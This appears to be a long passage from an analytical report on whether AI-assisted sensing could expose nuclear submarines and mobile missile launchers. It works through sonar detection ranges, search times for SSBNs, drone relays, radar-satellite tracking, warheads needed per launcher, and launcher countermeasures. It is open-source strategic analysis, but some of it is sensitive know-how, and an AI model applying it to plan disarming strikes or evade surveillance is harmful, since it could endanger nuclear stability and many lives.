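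Suppose the source level is 120 decibels, the noise level 75, the array gain 20 and the detection threshold 5. The signal excess is then zero at a transmission loss of 60 decibels, which spherical spreading produces one kilometer from the submarine. If better software lowers the threshold by 5 decibels, the sonar can detect the submarine at a loss of up to 65 decibels. With spherical spreading, the detection range grows by a factor of 10^(5/20), to about 1.8 kilometers. If spreading becomes cylindrical after the first kilometer, the range grows by a factor of 10^(5/10), to about 3.2 kilometers.

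Navies have worked for decades to make submarines quieter and therefore harder to detect. They mount machinery on flexible rafts, redesign propellers and remove noisy gears. *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, by Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, published in 2025 by the London defense institute RUSI, compares China's Type 093A attack submarine to a Soviet design from the 1970s. The Japanese navy easily picked up the steady tones of a Type 093A near the Senkaku Islands in 2018. Black and Kaushal expect the next class, the Type 095, to be comparable to the improved version of Russia's *Akula* class, partly because its larger hull has room for better sound insulation.

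Early Type 094 SSBNs were estimated to be a hundred times louder than the quietest American or Russian boats, a gap of 20 decibels if the estimate refers to acoustic power. Closing that gap would cancel four 5-decibel improvements in processing. It would also cut the detection range to a tenth if sound spreads spherically, or a hundredth if it spreads cylindrically.

Quieting also has diminishing returns. Stefanick expects design changes over the next 20 years to reduce detection range only slightly, because a submarine that is already hard to hear above the background gains little from becoming quieter. For the quietest fleets, the large reductions in detection range may therefore have already happened.

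Stefanick reports detection ranges that Chinese navy researchers calculated for two American systems in and near the Miyako Strait, a main route from China's coastal seas to the Pacific. The systems are SOSUS, a long array on the seabed, and TACTAS, an array that a ship tows. Broadband processing adds up noise over a wide range of frequencies, while narrowband processing looks for steady tones.

| Range in kilometers | TACTAS, broadband | TACTAS, narrowband | SOSUS, broadband | SOSUS, narrowband |
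|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow submarine | 1–3 | 1–6 | 5–52 | 30–63 |
| Fast submarine | 3–46 | 4–49 | 50–89 | 52–90 |

The strait is about 250 kilometers wide. Three seabed arrays could cover it if each had a detection range of 52 kilometers, but it would take 25 if the range were 5 kilometers. Variations in noise and transmission loss account for this tenfold difference in range, which is equivalent to 10 to 20 decibels in the sonar equation. A 5-decibel improvement in processing would therefore help, but by less than the difference between good and bad conditions. Off Hainan, where China bases SSBNs, transmission loss can change by 20 to 30 decibels with a small change of direction.

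### Ten attack submarines against five SSBNs

Stefanick uses the random-search formula to estimate how long the US Navy would need to find five SSBNs in a bastion of 3 million square kilometers, roughly the size of either China's or Russia's patrol areas. He assumes that ten American attack submarines search the bastion at 10 kilometers an hour. Each detects every SSBN within 10 kilometers, which gives it a sweep width of 20 kilometers, and never raises a false alarm.

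Other assumptions in the calculation favor the searchers. Each SSBN stays in its own fifth of the bastion, the US Navy knows the boundaries, and it assigns two attack submarines to each part. Nobody tries to find or stop the attack submarines. Each pair sweeps 400 square kilometers an hour, so it needs about 63 days to cover its 600,000 square kilometers once. If the SSBNs stayed still, the searchers would find all five in that time.

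If the SSBNs move at even a few kilometers an hour, the search becomes random, and searchers need about 180 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding any given SSBN. The chance of finding all five by then is 77 percent. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is only about 10 percent, and the chance of having found just one or two is 28 percent.

The next table shows how these results would change if the detection range grew or shrank by 5 decibels, with all of Stefanick's other assumptions unchanged.

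| Detection range | Chance of finding all five in 60 days | Time for a 90% chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 km (SSBNs 5 dB quieter, cylindrical spreading) | 0.1% | 765 days |
| 5.6 km (SSBNs 5 dB quieter, spherical spreading) | 1% | 430 days |
| 10 km (Stefanick's assumption) | 9% | 242 days |
| 18 km (processing 5 dB better, spherical spreading) | 37% | 136 days |
| 32 km (processing 5 dB better, cylindrical spreading) | 78% | 76 days |

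A gain of 5 decibels would directly substitute for 8 to 22 extra attack submarines, a large number for a navy that has about 50, but the campaign would still take months. The same ten submarines would need a detection range of roughly 240 kilometers to have a 90 percent chance of finding all five targets in ten days. That would require an improvement of about 14 decibels with cylindrical spreading or 28 with spherical spreading. In Newhall's simulation of an array surrounded by moving ships, even perfect knowledge of the noise produced a gain of only 10 decibels.

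Analysis can also save the time that crews spend on false contacts. Stefanick notes that the delay depends roughly on the number of false contacts per hour times the hours needed to check each one. If a submarine met a false contact every 20 hours and took 10 hours to check it, a 180-day search would take 270 days. Software that dismissed false contacts immediately would save those 90 days but could not shorten the original 180.

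The least realistic assumption is that the defender does nothing. The same mathematics applies to the defender's search for the attack submarines. If its seabed sensors and drones would find an attack submarine at three times the rate at which that submarine would find an SSBN, the defender has a 75 percent chance of making the first discovery. More sensors raise that chance even if the defender does not know where the attack submarine is. An SSBN's captain can also lead a suspected follower past known sensors, a tactic that Cold War analysts called delousing.

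An attack submarine that finds an SSBN still has to follow it. With passive sonar, it must keep maneuvering to estimate the distance while staying quiet and moving faster than its target. Stefanick considers long, covert trailing unreliable without an advantage in both speed and quietness. The best option is to start following each SSBN as it leaves port in peacetime, which avoids the search but occupies much of the attack submarine fleet indefinitely.

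American SSBNs patrol an area about ten times as large. If everything else stayed the same, Stefanick's 180 days would become almost five years.

### A relay of 100,000 drones

Since attack submarines are scarce, many predictions about transparent oceans involve underwater drones. Stefanick calculates how many drones an attacker would need to follow SSBNs across 10 million square kilometers of open ocean.

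The first constraint is energy. Chinese naval researchers estimated that a large American drone called Proteus, refitted with a hydrogen-oxygen power system, could travel 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 kilometers an hour, but only 560 kilometers at 19. It could follow a slow submarine for about 12 days and a faster one for little more than a day. Following even the slow submarine through a ten-week patrol would take at least six drones in turn. Diesel engines extend the range but make too much noise. A small reactor would solve the energy problem, but Stefanick expects a quiet nuclear-powered drone to cost almost as much as an attack submarine.

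Each drone must therefore hand the trail over to another before its energy runs out. The attacker can't predict where this will happen, because the drone follows the SSBN. Stefanick assumes that one drone can signal another 10 kilometers away. To have a replacement within reach everywhere, the attacker needs a grid of drones 10 kilometers apart, or one for every 100 square kilometers. That requires 100,000 drones on station, plus many more under repair or traveling to and from port.

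The number of drones the attacker needs depends on how far apart they can communicate covertly. The attacker would need 400,000 drones if they could signal each other over only 5 kilometers, but about 11,000 if they could do so over 30. Stefanick considers 10 kilometers generous, because a sound loud enough to carry that far would probably alert the SSBN.

Better analysis could extend the range at which drones communicate covertly, because a receiver that knows a signal's code can detect it when it is too faint for other listeners, just as a matched filter can find a faint echo. If smarter coding doubled that range, the fleet would shrink to 25,000 drones. Stefanick's calculation also covers only fleets whose drones communicate solely by sound, so it is weaker evidence against other designs. A drone might instead release a small buoy that radios a satellite an hour later, when a submarine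 moving at five knots would still be within about nine kilometers. Replacements could then come from much farther away, although they would have to find the SSBN again and the radio signal might reveal the operation.

### Why defenders may benefit first

Stefanick argues more broadly that the technologies that could threaten SSBNs are easier to use for protecting them. A defender works close to home, so its drones have short journeys and can recharge at docking stations. Its seabed sensors can send data to shore by cable. It can use active sonar freely because it does not need to hide, and it can separate the transmitters from the receivers so that an intruder who hears a pulse does not know where the receivers are. Aircraft protected by land-based air defenses can then follow up a detection. An attacker needs stealth, long endurance and covert communication. Stefanick infers that for similar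 spending, China could keep far more drones protecting its SSBNs than the United States could keep hunting them.

Russia and China are building such defenses. Russia has a seabed listening system called Harmony, and a Russian design bureau has advertised Surrogat, an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine and has a range of 1,400 kilometers. In 2017, Chinese state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi, or about $300 million, on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

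Stefanick thinks neural networks will follow the same pattern. With enough training data, they can outperform older methods at particular tasks, and the most successful ones also use ocean physics and conventional signal processing. But their performance still gets worse as the signal gets fainter. A defender with fixed sensors in familiar waters can record the background continuously and check the results against the known movements of its own ships, while an attacker has much less data from those waters.

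This argument assumes that the United States, China and Russia will make progress in parallel. An attacker many years ahead might have much better drones and software, although the defender would still have short distances, cables and air cover. Stefanick also wrote before AI systems could do much scientific research. The US Defense Department cleared the text for publication in February 2024, and the section on AI covers software that classifies sounds or generates fake ones, not AI that invents new sensors. The conclusion that SSBNs will remain reliable for 20 years is therefore strongest if technology progresses at an ordinary pace.

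### Two assessments from 2026

Sanchez examines whether the technologies most often mentioned in the debate, including quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, could expose SSBNs to a disarming strike. Sanchez finds that only AI applied to passive sonar processing improves detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez judges it "highly unlikely" that a threat to SSBNs will emerge in the coming decades.

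The sonar result agrees with the experiments on fixed recordings, in which better processing extended detection ranges by a useful but modest amount. This result concerns the direct substitution of intelligence for hardware. The forecast for the coming decades also depends on how quickly AI speeds up research and manufacturing. If AI made it possible to complete 30 years of sensor development in five, a threat that was decades away at the normal pace would arrive much sooner.

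In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor consider "kill webs," networks that link many sensors and weapons so that data can take another route if the enemy destroys part of the network. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that underwater physics sharply limits such networks, so stealth will matter more than connectivity.

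Most radio waves fade within meters in seawater, so underwater drones have to communicate by sound. An acoustic link might carry a few thousand bits a second over several kilometers, and a message takes almost seven seconds to travel 10 kilometers. An AI system in a distant data center therefore can't receive everything the drones' sensors record. Much of the AI would have to run on the drones themselves, which have little energy to spare for computing. Sensors connected by cable avoid this problem, but an attacker could hardly lay cables across an enemy's bastion unnoticed.

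Brookings describes the seas as far from transparent "for now," a weaker claim than Sanchez's. Its study is not fully independent of Stefanick, who is a nonresident fellow at Brookings and credits Jones with ideas on related topics.

### China's claim of a 5 percent chance of escape

In August 2025, a team led by the engineer Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a study of an AI system that directs the hunt for a submarine, in the Chinese journal *Electronics Optics & Control*. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%* that only one submarine in 20 would escape.

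The system described in DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) combines data from sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, other underwater sensors and radar with measurements of the water's temperature and saltiness. It keeps a current picture of the sea and uses it to decide what to do next, instead of following a fixed search pattern. DW reports that the system found the target in about 95 percent of computer simulations and could adapt when the submarine zigzagged or released decoys. It also turned the data into simple recommendations for the crew. Its developers hope to add drone swarms, surface ships and underwater robots.

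Analysis could make each sensor's next look more useful. A search planner that adjusts the search after every new reading should waste fewer buoys, and a model of the water can show where shadow zones are likely to be.

However, the simulation assumed that the hardware was already in place. Black and Kaushal point out that it relied on several linked layers of active and passive sensors, and presumably on detailed knowledge of the target's sound. They think it supports the concept of a layered, AI-assisted defense, but they see no proof that China has built and tested the necessary sensors, processing centers and underwater communication links. They expect such a defense to work mainly at chokepoints and in waters that China controls, because filling larger areas with sensors would be difficult. Paul Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could make submarine hunting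 more successful, but that a fully integrated network seemed optimistic at present.

A rough calculation shows why sonar buoys are impractical for searching large areas of ocean. Suppose a buoy can hear a quiet submarine within 5 kilometers and its battery lasts eight hours. Covering 3 million square kilometers would take at least 38,000 buoys at a time, or about 115,000 a day. They would be practical in a strait or around a recent sighting, where a helicopter would normally use them.

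Even a 5 percent chance of escape per submarine might be too high for a disarming strike. If such a network somehow covered every ocean, and the 12 American SSBNs not in long-term maintenance were all at sea, the chance of catching all 12 would be about 54 percent, assuming independent results.

The network would also be near China's coast, where its main targets would be American attack submarines. If it worked, it would protect Chinese SSBNs from the kind of search that Stefanick modeled. The claim therefore mostly supports Stefanick's view that defenders benefit first, although news reports presented the network as a threat to submarines in general.

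### Predictions of transparent oceans by the 2030s

Some writers expect such networks to spread much farther. Armed Forces Press (2025) quotes a prediction that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies. According to Asia Times, David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, says this could happen in the mid-2030s and compares the change to the effect of radar on aircraft.

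Stupples argues on the website of City St George's that AI can combine clues that mean little separately, watch without getting tired and learn how submarines usually move. The statistics of detection support the first point. In the earlier example, halving a detector's *d* cut the share of submarines it found from 90 to 18 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Four of the weaker detectors, observing the same place at the same time with independent errors, would together be as good as the stronger one. But this works only if the network is dense enough for the coverage of four sensors to overlap. The prediction therefore assumes rapid growth in the number of sensors as well as better AI, and supporters often point to the spread of uncrewed surface vessels.

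AI could also greatly improve submarine detection without new sensors. Kaushal argued in RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have enough high-quality sensors and that the difficulty is sorting through more data than people can handle. AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, plans to use AI on P-8A patrol aircraft to process the masses of data from their sonar buoys (Breaking Defense, 2024). If crews now ignore much of that data, software could improve the search immediately, as it could with unexamined satellite images of mobile launchers. This would help most where aircraft already drop buoys, but not in parts of the ocean without sensors.

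Kaushal's two positions are consistent, because analysts can have too much data from the places they watch and none from the rest of the sea. They may be short of analysis in the Luzon Strait but short of hardware in the middle of the Pacific.

China is trying to extend the area it watches. Its "Transparent Ocean" program has five layers, according to Asia Times, which include satellites, uncrewed boats, underwater gliders, seabed sensors and a data center. Undersea cables and docking stations would let drones recharge without surfacing. Erickson (2026) told a US congressional commission on China that the country's ability to hunt submarines is uneven but improving, particularly inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Horowitz (2026) told the same commission that China has the ambition to challenge American undersea power, "though not yet the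 capacity."

Cautious observers more often give later dates. The Hoover Institution says that drones, quantum sensors and seabed sensors might revolutionize submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s, but that all face substantial development problems. Large American underwater drones show how long such problems can last. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that Boeing's Orca is about five years behind schedule and that another large drone, the Manta Ray, should be operational in about a decade.

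Advanced AI might shorten the design work, but a navy would still have to build the drones, test them at sea and keep thousands of them running. Horowitz thinks China could easily take the lead in fielding new undersea technology over the next 10 to 15 years. Horowitz attributes this to China's stronger defense industry and greater willingness to deploy imperfect systems, not to better algorithms.

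## Models of tracking mobile launchers from space and the air

Cameras and radar in orbit can detect a missile launcher on a road because, unlike a submarine, it isn't hidden by the ocean. Following it is harder, because a truck moves much faster than a patrolling submarine and no satellite in low orbit can stay above it. Researchers have modeled how well satellites and drones could follow launchers and how many warheads it would take to hit them.

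### What satellites can see

A satellite in low orbit must move fast to stay up, so it sees any one place only briefly. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, calculates how long a pass lasts for radar satellites 1,000 kilometers up, which circle the Earth every 105 minutes. Each can detect vehicles up to 2,800 kilometers away, so its field of view spans 44 of the 360 degrees around the Earth. A place directly under its path therefore stays in view for at most 44/360 of the orbit, or about 13 minutes. Continuous coverage takes a ring of about eight satellites, and extending it to all latitudes between 65 degrees north and 65 degrees south takes three such rings.

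A satellite can stay over one spot only from about 36,000 kilometers above the equator. Radar works badly from there because the pulse spreads out on the way down and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The same radar would receive an echo about 1.7 million times weaker from 36,000 kilometers than from 1,000 kilometers.

Fetter and Sankaran estimate that cameras have the daylight and fairly clear sky they need about 30 percent of the time over land. They checked hourly weather in 2021 for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. Cameras could have seen all four bases at the same time for less than 1 percent of the year. They conclude that even continuous optical coverage should not seriously threaten nuclear forces.

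Radar avoids that problem and works in two ways. Synthetic aperture radar takes still pictures, either coarse ones of a wide area or sharp ones of a small area. Moving-target radar picks out vehicles by the Doppler shift, the slight change in an echo's frequency when an object approaches or recedes. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own motion causes a far larger shift. Canada's RADARSAT-2 has nevertheless detected passenger cars moving as slowly as 8 kilometers an hour.

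Radar can also see through some covers. In 2020, commercial radar images revealed a North Korean submarine under a dockside awning that hid it from cameras (38 North, *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine at North Korea’s Sinpo*, 2020). But the short radar waves that give sharp images do not get through dense trees, and no radar in orbit can see into a mountain tunnel. A defender can also jam a radar satellite with a fairly weak transmitter, because the jamming signal spreads out only on its way up to the satellite, while the radar's signal spreads out on the way down and again on the way back.

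### A launcher out of sight for half an hour

Suppose a launcher travels at 50 kilometers an hour and nobody sees it for 30 minutes. It may be anywhere within 25 kilometers of its last known position, an area of about 1,960 square kilometers. If it has to stay on a single road, it is somewhere along a 50-kilometer stretch.

A weapon's flight time adds to this gap. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes, and say cruise missiles would take hours to reach nuclear targets inside Russia or China. A submarine can shorten the flight by launching close to its target. Von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on “The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability”*, gives a time of about ten minutes from the waters off Norway to Moscow.

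The table shows how many warheads an attacker would need to destroy one launcher. It uses Li's figures: a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.9 kilometers, and China has 0.17 kilometers of standard road per square kilometer.

| Delay between sighting and firing | Flight time | Area the launcher could be in | Warheads to cover its roads | Warheads to cover the whole area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
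| None | 10 minutes | 220 km² | 6 | 13 |
| None | 30 minutes | 1,960 km² | 58 | 119 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 3,490 km² | 103 | 211 |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 7,850 km² | 232 | 475 |

Eliminating the half-hour delay cuts the number of warheads needed to a quarter if the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and to a sixteenth if it takes ten. Faster analysis therefore helps most when the attacker already has weapons nearby. Even with instant analysis, an attacker needs nine times as many warheads if its missiles take 30 minutes to arrive as it does if they take ten.

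Predicting the route can save more warheads. If the analyst knows which road the launcher will take, nine warheads can cover the 50-kilometer stretch, compared with 58 for all the roads in the area. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate several to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can choose among roads or drive off them.

### Twenty-one radar satellites over China

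Li modeled a radar system that the United States was planning in the early 2000s. Congress had canceled an earlier version, the 24-satellite Discoverer II, in 2000 because its cost and schedule were uncertain. Li assumed that the new system would have 21 satellites and could detect a launcher moving toward or away from a satellite at as little as 2.4 kilometers an hour. In Li's scenario, the Chinese crew would drive the launcher at 20 kilometers an hour on a cloudy day in peacetime.

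Li found that the crew could often escape the radar with simple measures. If they drive the launcher three meters from a row of three-story buildings, the buildings hide it from any satellite on that side less than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also can't detect moving vehicles almost directly beneath it, because the echo from the ground is too strong. That leaves a satellite passing overhead less than two minutes, out of a possible 13, to detect the launcher, and most passes never get that high. Trees on both sides of a road would hide the launcher almost completely, but a satellite in line with the road could have a clear view, so the crew would also need to know roughly where the satellites were.

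Moving-target radar also loses a vehicle that travels at right angles to the line of sight, because the vehicle is neither approaching nor receding. Li estimates that this gap in tracking lasts 36 to 100 seconds, or 200 to 560 meters of travel, if the launcher drives straight. Almost every turn creates such a gap. If the turn is at a busy intersection, the radar may be unable to distinguish the launcher from other vehicles leaving the intersection.

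Better analysis could help a lot at intersections, for example by comparing the vehicles' size and acceleration. If a route has 20 busy intersections and software picks the right vehicle 90 percent of the time at each one, it has a 12 percent chance of following the launcher to the end. If it is right 99 percent of the time, the chance rises to 82 percent. The chance of following 20 launchers on such routes without a mistake is about 2 percent if the software is right 99 percent of the time, and 67 percent if it is right 99.9 percent of the time. No software can follow a launcher through a long stretch of forest where the radar receives no echo, though it could guess where the launcher will come out.

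Finally, the crew could weaken the echo by enclosing the launcher in a flat-sided metal box that reflects the pulses away from the satellite. A target's *radar cross-section* is the area of an ideal reflector that would return an equally strong echo. Li assumes 10 square meters for an ordinary launcher. With a cross-section of 0.2 square meters, the radar's range would fall from 2,800 to 1,310 kilometers. Because the satellites orbit at 1,000 kilometers, each radar would reach only a small area beneath it, and the system would need 200 satellites to keep the same coverage. At 0.01 square meters, Li's theoretical limit from most directions, it would need 2,139.

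Signal processing could recover part of this loss. Track-before-detect, which adds up weak signals along possible paths, has a theoretical gain of about 6 decibels in sonar. If a similar gain let the radar detect echoes a quarter as strong, Li's formula implies that about 50 satellites, rather than 110, could follow a launcher with a cross-section of 0.5 square meters. Better analysis would then substitute for about 60 satellites, though the radar would still need the other 50.

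Li also considered what would happen if the United States already knew where the launchers were. A missile from a submarine 4,000 kilometers away would take 14 minutes to arrive, so the United States would need 8 to 16 warheads to target a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour. China was expected to have about 20 such launchers, so a few hundred warheads would have had a good chance of destroying them all. Li concluded that the launchers' safety depended on staying hidden, because moving during an attack would not save such a small force.

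The number of launchers has since changed that result. China now has 132 mobile ICBM launchers, not counting those for the DF-61. Attacking each with 8 to 16 warheads would take 1,056 to 2,112 warheads. The 12 American SSBNs not in long-term maintenance carry roughly 960 to 1,200, and some would be in the wrong ocean. Correctly predicting the road each launcher would take would cut the number needed to four warheads per launcher, or 528 in total. So analysis could make up for a shortage of warheads if it located all 132 launchers at about the same time and predicted every route correctly.

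### Roads and drones in North Korea

North Korea is a much easier case for an attacker. *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), by the political scientists Lieber and Press, summarizes their model, which used commercial mapping software to estimate how much of the country's road network American sensors could watch. They found that existing radar satellites could photograph the roads around North Korean missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and that drones could watch the entire road network indefinitely. Some drones would have to fly inside North Korean airspace, but Lieber and Press think stealthy ones probably could.

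The drones matter more than the satellites in this model. In a 90-minute gap between observations, a launcher moving at 50 kilometers an hour could go anywhere within about 17,700 square kilometers, an area equal to 15 percent of North Korea. A drone that keeps the launcher in view eliminates that gap, although the weapon still needs time to arrive.

Lieber and Press say their results understate American surveillance because they leave out optical satellites, allies' satellites and hidden ground sensors. But the model measures how much road the sensors can view, and an analyst may not recognize every launcher on that road. According to the Arms Control Association's *Advances in North Korea’s Missile Program and What Comes Next*, North Korea constantly moves its launchers in and out of caves, tunnels and warehouses. Software could monitor thousands of kilometers of road at once, flag a launcher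 as it came out of a tunnel, and help planners decide which roads to watch if they had too few drones. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) counts only about 15 to 20 North Korean missile operating bases, so the search could start from a short list of places.

Drones would be much less useful against Russia or China than against North Korea. At an altitude of 18 kilometers, the horizon is about 480 kilometers away, and hills block some of the view at that distance. A drone off the coast could see across much of North Korea but only the edge of China. Fetter and Sankaran point out that aircraft cannot fly over an adversary's territory in peacetime and are vulnerable to air defenses in war. Better analysis might help plan safer flight paths, but it would not let a drone see past the horizon.

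Lieber and Press argue more broadly that improved sensors are making nuclear forces vulnerable. In letters published in 2018, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald object that the argument lists improvements in finding these forces without comparing them with what the hiding side could do. They expect better tactics, electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons to offset some of the gains. Lieber and Press accept that countermeasures can work, which is why they think rich countries will find it easier than poor ones to protect their forces. But they reply that the job has become harder for launcher crews, who now have to time their movements around growing fleets of radar satellites and watch for hidden ground sensors.

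Snyder and Pelopidas argue in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press give no valid technical reason to think American SSBNs are becoming vulnerable. This is a serious objection to Lieber and Press's claim about a new era, but it does not affect their estimate for North Korean roads.

In *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald found that space radar was vulnerable to several countermeasures that are cheap or already available, and was therefore unlikely to undermine mobile missiles. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) said that researchers had greatly underestimated how hard launchers are to track because they implicitly assumed the launchers would be operated poorly. This criticism applies less to Li's model, in which crews choose their weather and roads carefully. Real crews may be less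 careful than Li's but more careful than those MacDonald says other researchers assumed, especially if they have to leave their bases in a hurry.

### Hundreds of small radar satellites

Cost was once the main obstacle to tracking vehicles from space. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of a system with 21 large radar satellites. Building and operating it for 20 years would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion. It could have imaged a given area at one-meter resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 percent of the time. Imaging the area 75 percent of the time would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each.

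Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran cite a fleet of 18 launched by the Finnish company ICEYE, which has now launched dozens more. The satellites weigh 85 kilograms, cost $5 million to $10 million each and can take pictures with 25-centimeter resolution. Each can survey only about a hundredth as much area per orbit as a satellite in the CBO study, but costs between a hundredth and a two-hundredth as much, so a dollar buys at most about twice as much area. The main gain is that an attacker can buy a hundred small satellites for the price of one large one, and they pass over a launcher at different times.

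Suppose each small satellite can photograph a given place once a day, and the satellites take their pictures at evenly spaced times. The table shows the area that could contain a launcher moving at 50 kilometers an hour when a missile lands, if the attacker fires just before the next picture. It assumes that every picture is clear and that the analyst has already identified the launcher in the last one.

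| Radar satellites | Time between looks | Area with a 10-minute flight | Area with a 30-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72 minutes | 14,700 km² | 22,700 km² |
| 100 | 14 minutes | 1,300 km² | 4,300 km² |
| 1,000 | 1.4 minutes | 290 km² | 2,200 km² |

Going from 20 to 100 satellites cuts the area by at least four-fifths in both cases. Going from 100 to 1,000 cuts it by more than three-quarters if the weapon is close, but only by about half if it is far away, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the missile's flight.

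Better scheduling could make a small fleet of radar satellites more effective. A radar can take either wide, coarse images or narrow, sharp ones, so software could use the coarse images to pick candidates for a closer look. But a satellite cannot image a place while it is below that place's horizon. If 20 satellites can each see a place once a day, they provide 20 looks a day, however well an AI schedules them.

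Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could persistently watch the Earth's surface. That many satellites is no longer implausible, since SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink communication satellites in April 2024. The US Space Development Agency has begun building military networks of small satellites, and the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, are developing satellites to track moving vehicles. Progress in this hardware affects Li's conclusion more than better analysis does, because Li considered 200 radar satellites too expensive.

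*The Standstill Conundrum*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, predicts that such satellites, combined with AI analysis, will make it impossible to conceal mobile missiles. It expects the major nuclear powers to lose their secure retaliatory forces at about the same time, in 20 to 25 years. It says the necessary imaging technology and analytic tools already exist, so the remaining problem sounds mostly like one of scale and speed. But it relies partly on infrared sensors to see through cloud, and Li points out that heavy cloud blocks infrared as well as visible light. All-weather coverage would have to come from radar, which is vulnerable to trees, jamming and stealth.

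Even perfect coverage might not reveal which vehicles carry missiles. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile ICBM and launcher that would fit inside a vehicle identical on the outside to an ordinary semi-truck and about as heavy as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran argue that even with the sharpest satellite image, no one could have distinguished these trucks from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet highways. A clever analyst could still identify them by tracing trucks back to the missile bases they came from, but only with enough sensors to keep an unbroken record of their movements.

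Groups of satellites could also locate launchers by triangulating their radio signals. A defender could respond by using landlines, sending very short messages or putting out hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for each real one. Fetter and Sankaran add that armies may not use all their countermeasures in peacetime exercises, so an attacker could not be confident that its software would work in war. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, is more optimistic. Press accepts that early systems were easy to fool, but expects AI to get better at finding subtle patterns as it trains on more data about launchers. More data would help the software find launchers that look and behave as they did in the training data, but would help less against disguises that the defender saves for a war.

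### Steering a missile after launch

An attacker could overcome the flight-time problem by sending its missiles new target locations while they are in the air. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates. Press explains that enemies could jam or fake the signals, and that a receiver would give hackers a way into the weapon. Ordinary ballistic missile warheads also can't maneuver after they separate from the missile's last stage, about ten minutes after launch.

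The United States developed maneuvering warheads in the 1970s, and Fetter and Sankaran say such warheads can change course by hundreds of kilometers in the last minute of flight. That is far more than the 25 kilometers a launcher could drive during a half-hour flight. A country well ahead in AI might be more confident that it could protect the communication link to its missiles from hackers. It would still have to fit the missiles with receivers and maneuvering warheads, and keep a sensor watching each launcher until the final minutes. Another option is a weapon that carries its own sensor and searches for the launcher when it arrives.

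## Measurements of other signatures and the prospect of new ones

Radar satellites can image a missile launcher on a road, but not a submarine 100 meters down, because seawater absorbs radio waves. Besides making noise, a submarine distorts the Earth's magnetic field, stirs and slightly warms the water, and emits neutrinos from its reactor. Sanchez found that AI-assisted passive sonar is the only proposed technology that improves detection, but other writers expect new sensors to exploit these non-acoustic effects, or a superintelligence to discover a signature that nobody has thought of.

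### Magnetic disturbance

A submarine's steel hull acts like a huge, weak bar magnet. Physicists call such a source a dipole. At a distance r, its field is roughly

B = μ₀m / (4πr³),

where m is the strength of the magnet and μ₀ is a constant. Because the field falls with the cube of the distance, a sensor must become eight times as sensitive to double its range, and a thousand times as sensitive to reach ten times as far.

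Stefanick reports that a submarine's magnetic field is detectable at about 1,000 meters. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Determinants of Maximum Magnetic Anomaly Detection Distance*, cite a detection limit of 500 meters for an underwater vehicle 100 meters long. The calculations below use an assumed SSBN field of 100 picoteslas at one kilometer. The Earth's field is about 500,000 times stronger.

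The sea produces magnetic noise too, because salt water conducts electricity and waves move it through the Earth's magnetic field. *Compact Quantum Magnetometer System on an Agile Underwater Glider* cites estimates of 25 to 1,000 picoteslas for this noise. It also cites a review that put the smallest disturbance that could be reliably detected in practice at 5,000 picoteslas. Rocks, wrecks, solar activity and the aircraft carrying the sensor add to the clutter.

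The table applies the random-search formula to an aircraft that flies at 400 kilometers an hour, 300 meters above the submarine's depth, over a bastion of 3 million square kilometers. It assumes no false alarms.

| Weakest detectable field | Detection range | Flying time for a 95% chance of finding one SSBN |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 picoteslas | 270 m | Submarine is out of range |
| 1,000 picoteslas | 460 m | 31,700 hours |
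| 100 picoteslas | 1 km | 11,800 hours |
| 25 picoteslas | 1.6 km | 7,200 hours |
| 0.46 picoteslas | 6 km | 1,900 hours |

The last row matches a well-known prediction. *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) reports that researchers expect SQUIDs, magnetometers made from superconductors, to detect submarines six kilometers away. Ten aircraft carrying sensors with that range, each flying ten hours a day, could search the bastion in 19 days, compared with four months at a range of one kilometer. That would seriously threaten an SSBN if the aircraft could survive the bastion's air defenses.

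Background noise is a bigger obstacle than the sensor. SQUIDs can already measure fields far below 0.46 picoteslas in quiet conditions, but wave noise is about 50 to 2,000 times stronger than that level. Li and colleagues note that the larger of the sensor's own noise and the background noise determines the smallest change a system can measure. When they flew magnetic sensors on a drone around a moored cargo ship, the background was about 450 times as strong as the sensor noise, so a better sensor would have made no difference.

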